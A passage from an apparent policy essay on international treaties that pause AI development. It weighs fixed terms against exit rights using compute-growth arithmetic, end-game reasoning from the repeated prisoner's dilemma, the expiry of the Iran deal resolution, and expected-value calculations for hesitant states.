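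Finke acknowledges the main weakness of a fixed term. AI developers who are confident that members will not renew the agreement can spend its last years preparing to restart. Companies and lobbyists would also know exactly when to press governments not to renew. He thinks members might have to counter this by tightening the limits, which would then be harder to enforce.

The preparation could be lawful and very large. Suppose a member has 100,000 H100-equivalents and its stock doubles every year. After five years it has 3.2 million, which cuts the time for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 174 days to about five and a half. Unlike a sudden withdrawal, the restart would have a date that everyone knew in advance. But every member would have reason to be ready for it, and the race could resume at full speed on the first day.

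Game theory gives members another reason to comply less as a fixed term nears its end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate because each fears that if it cheats now, the other will stop cooperating. In a known final round, neither has that fear, so both cheat. If both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people usually cooperate until shortly before the end. The effect is weaker if the agreement might be extended, because a member that wants an extension still has a reputation to protect.

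The UN resolution behind the 2015 Iran deal shows how an end date can force a decision. The right to restore sanctions was due to lapse with the resolution on 18 October 2025, and Britain, France and Germany began to use it seven weeks earlier. The dispute continued after the end date, and in a letter of 2 December 2026, Iran objected that the UN Secretary-General was still reporting on a resolution that no longer existed (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026)).

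But a fixed term also benefits hesitant states. In the earlier example, a treaty had an 80 per cent chance of being worth +5 to a state and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, so without a way out, joining was worth 0. Suppose these gains and losses build up evenly over 20 years, and members vote on renewal after five. The state renews if the treaty has turned out well. If not, it declines, having lost only 5 of the 20. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, provided the others renew too. If there is an even chance that they refuse, joining is worth only 1.5.

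A right to leave at an exit cost of 3 made joining worth 3.4, slightly more than the fixed term offers. But if the exit cost is above 5, the fixed term is better for the hesitant state. An end date therefore adds most to an agreement with a high exit cost, like the MIRI draft, and much less to one like Finke's, where a member can leave on four months' notice and keep its chips.

The NPT's method would keep much of that benefit with less danger. Members would vote after five years, but the agreement would continue unless a majority that included both the United States and China decided to end it. A hesitant state would be guaranteed a hearing and have some bargaining power, but it could not count on being released. The vote should be held at least a year before any end date, and members' chips should stay under inspection for some time after the agreement ends. Otherwise, a government that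 meant to restart would do better to wait for the agreement to expire than to give notice of withdrawal.
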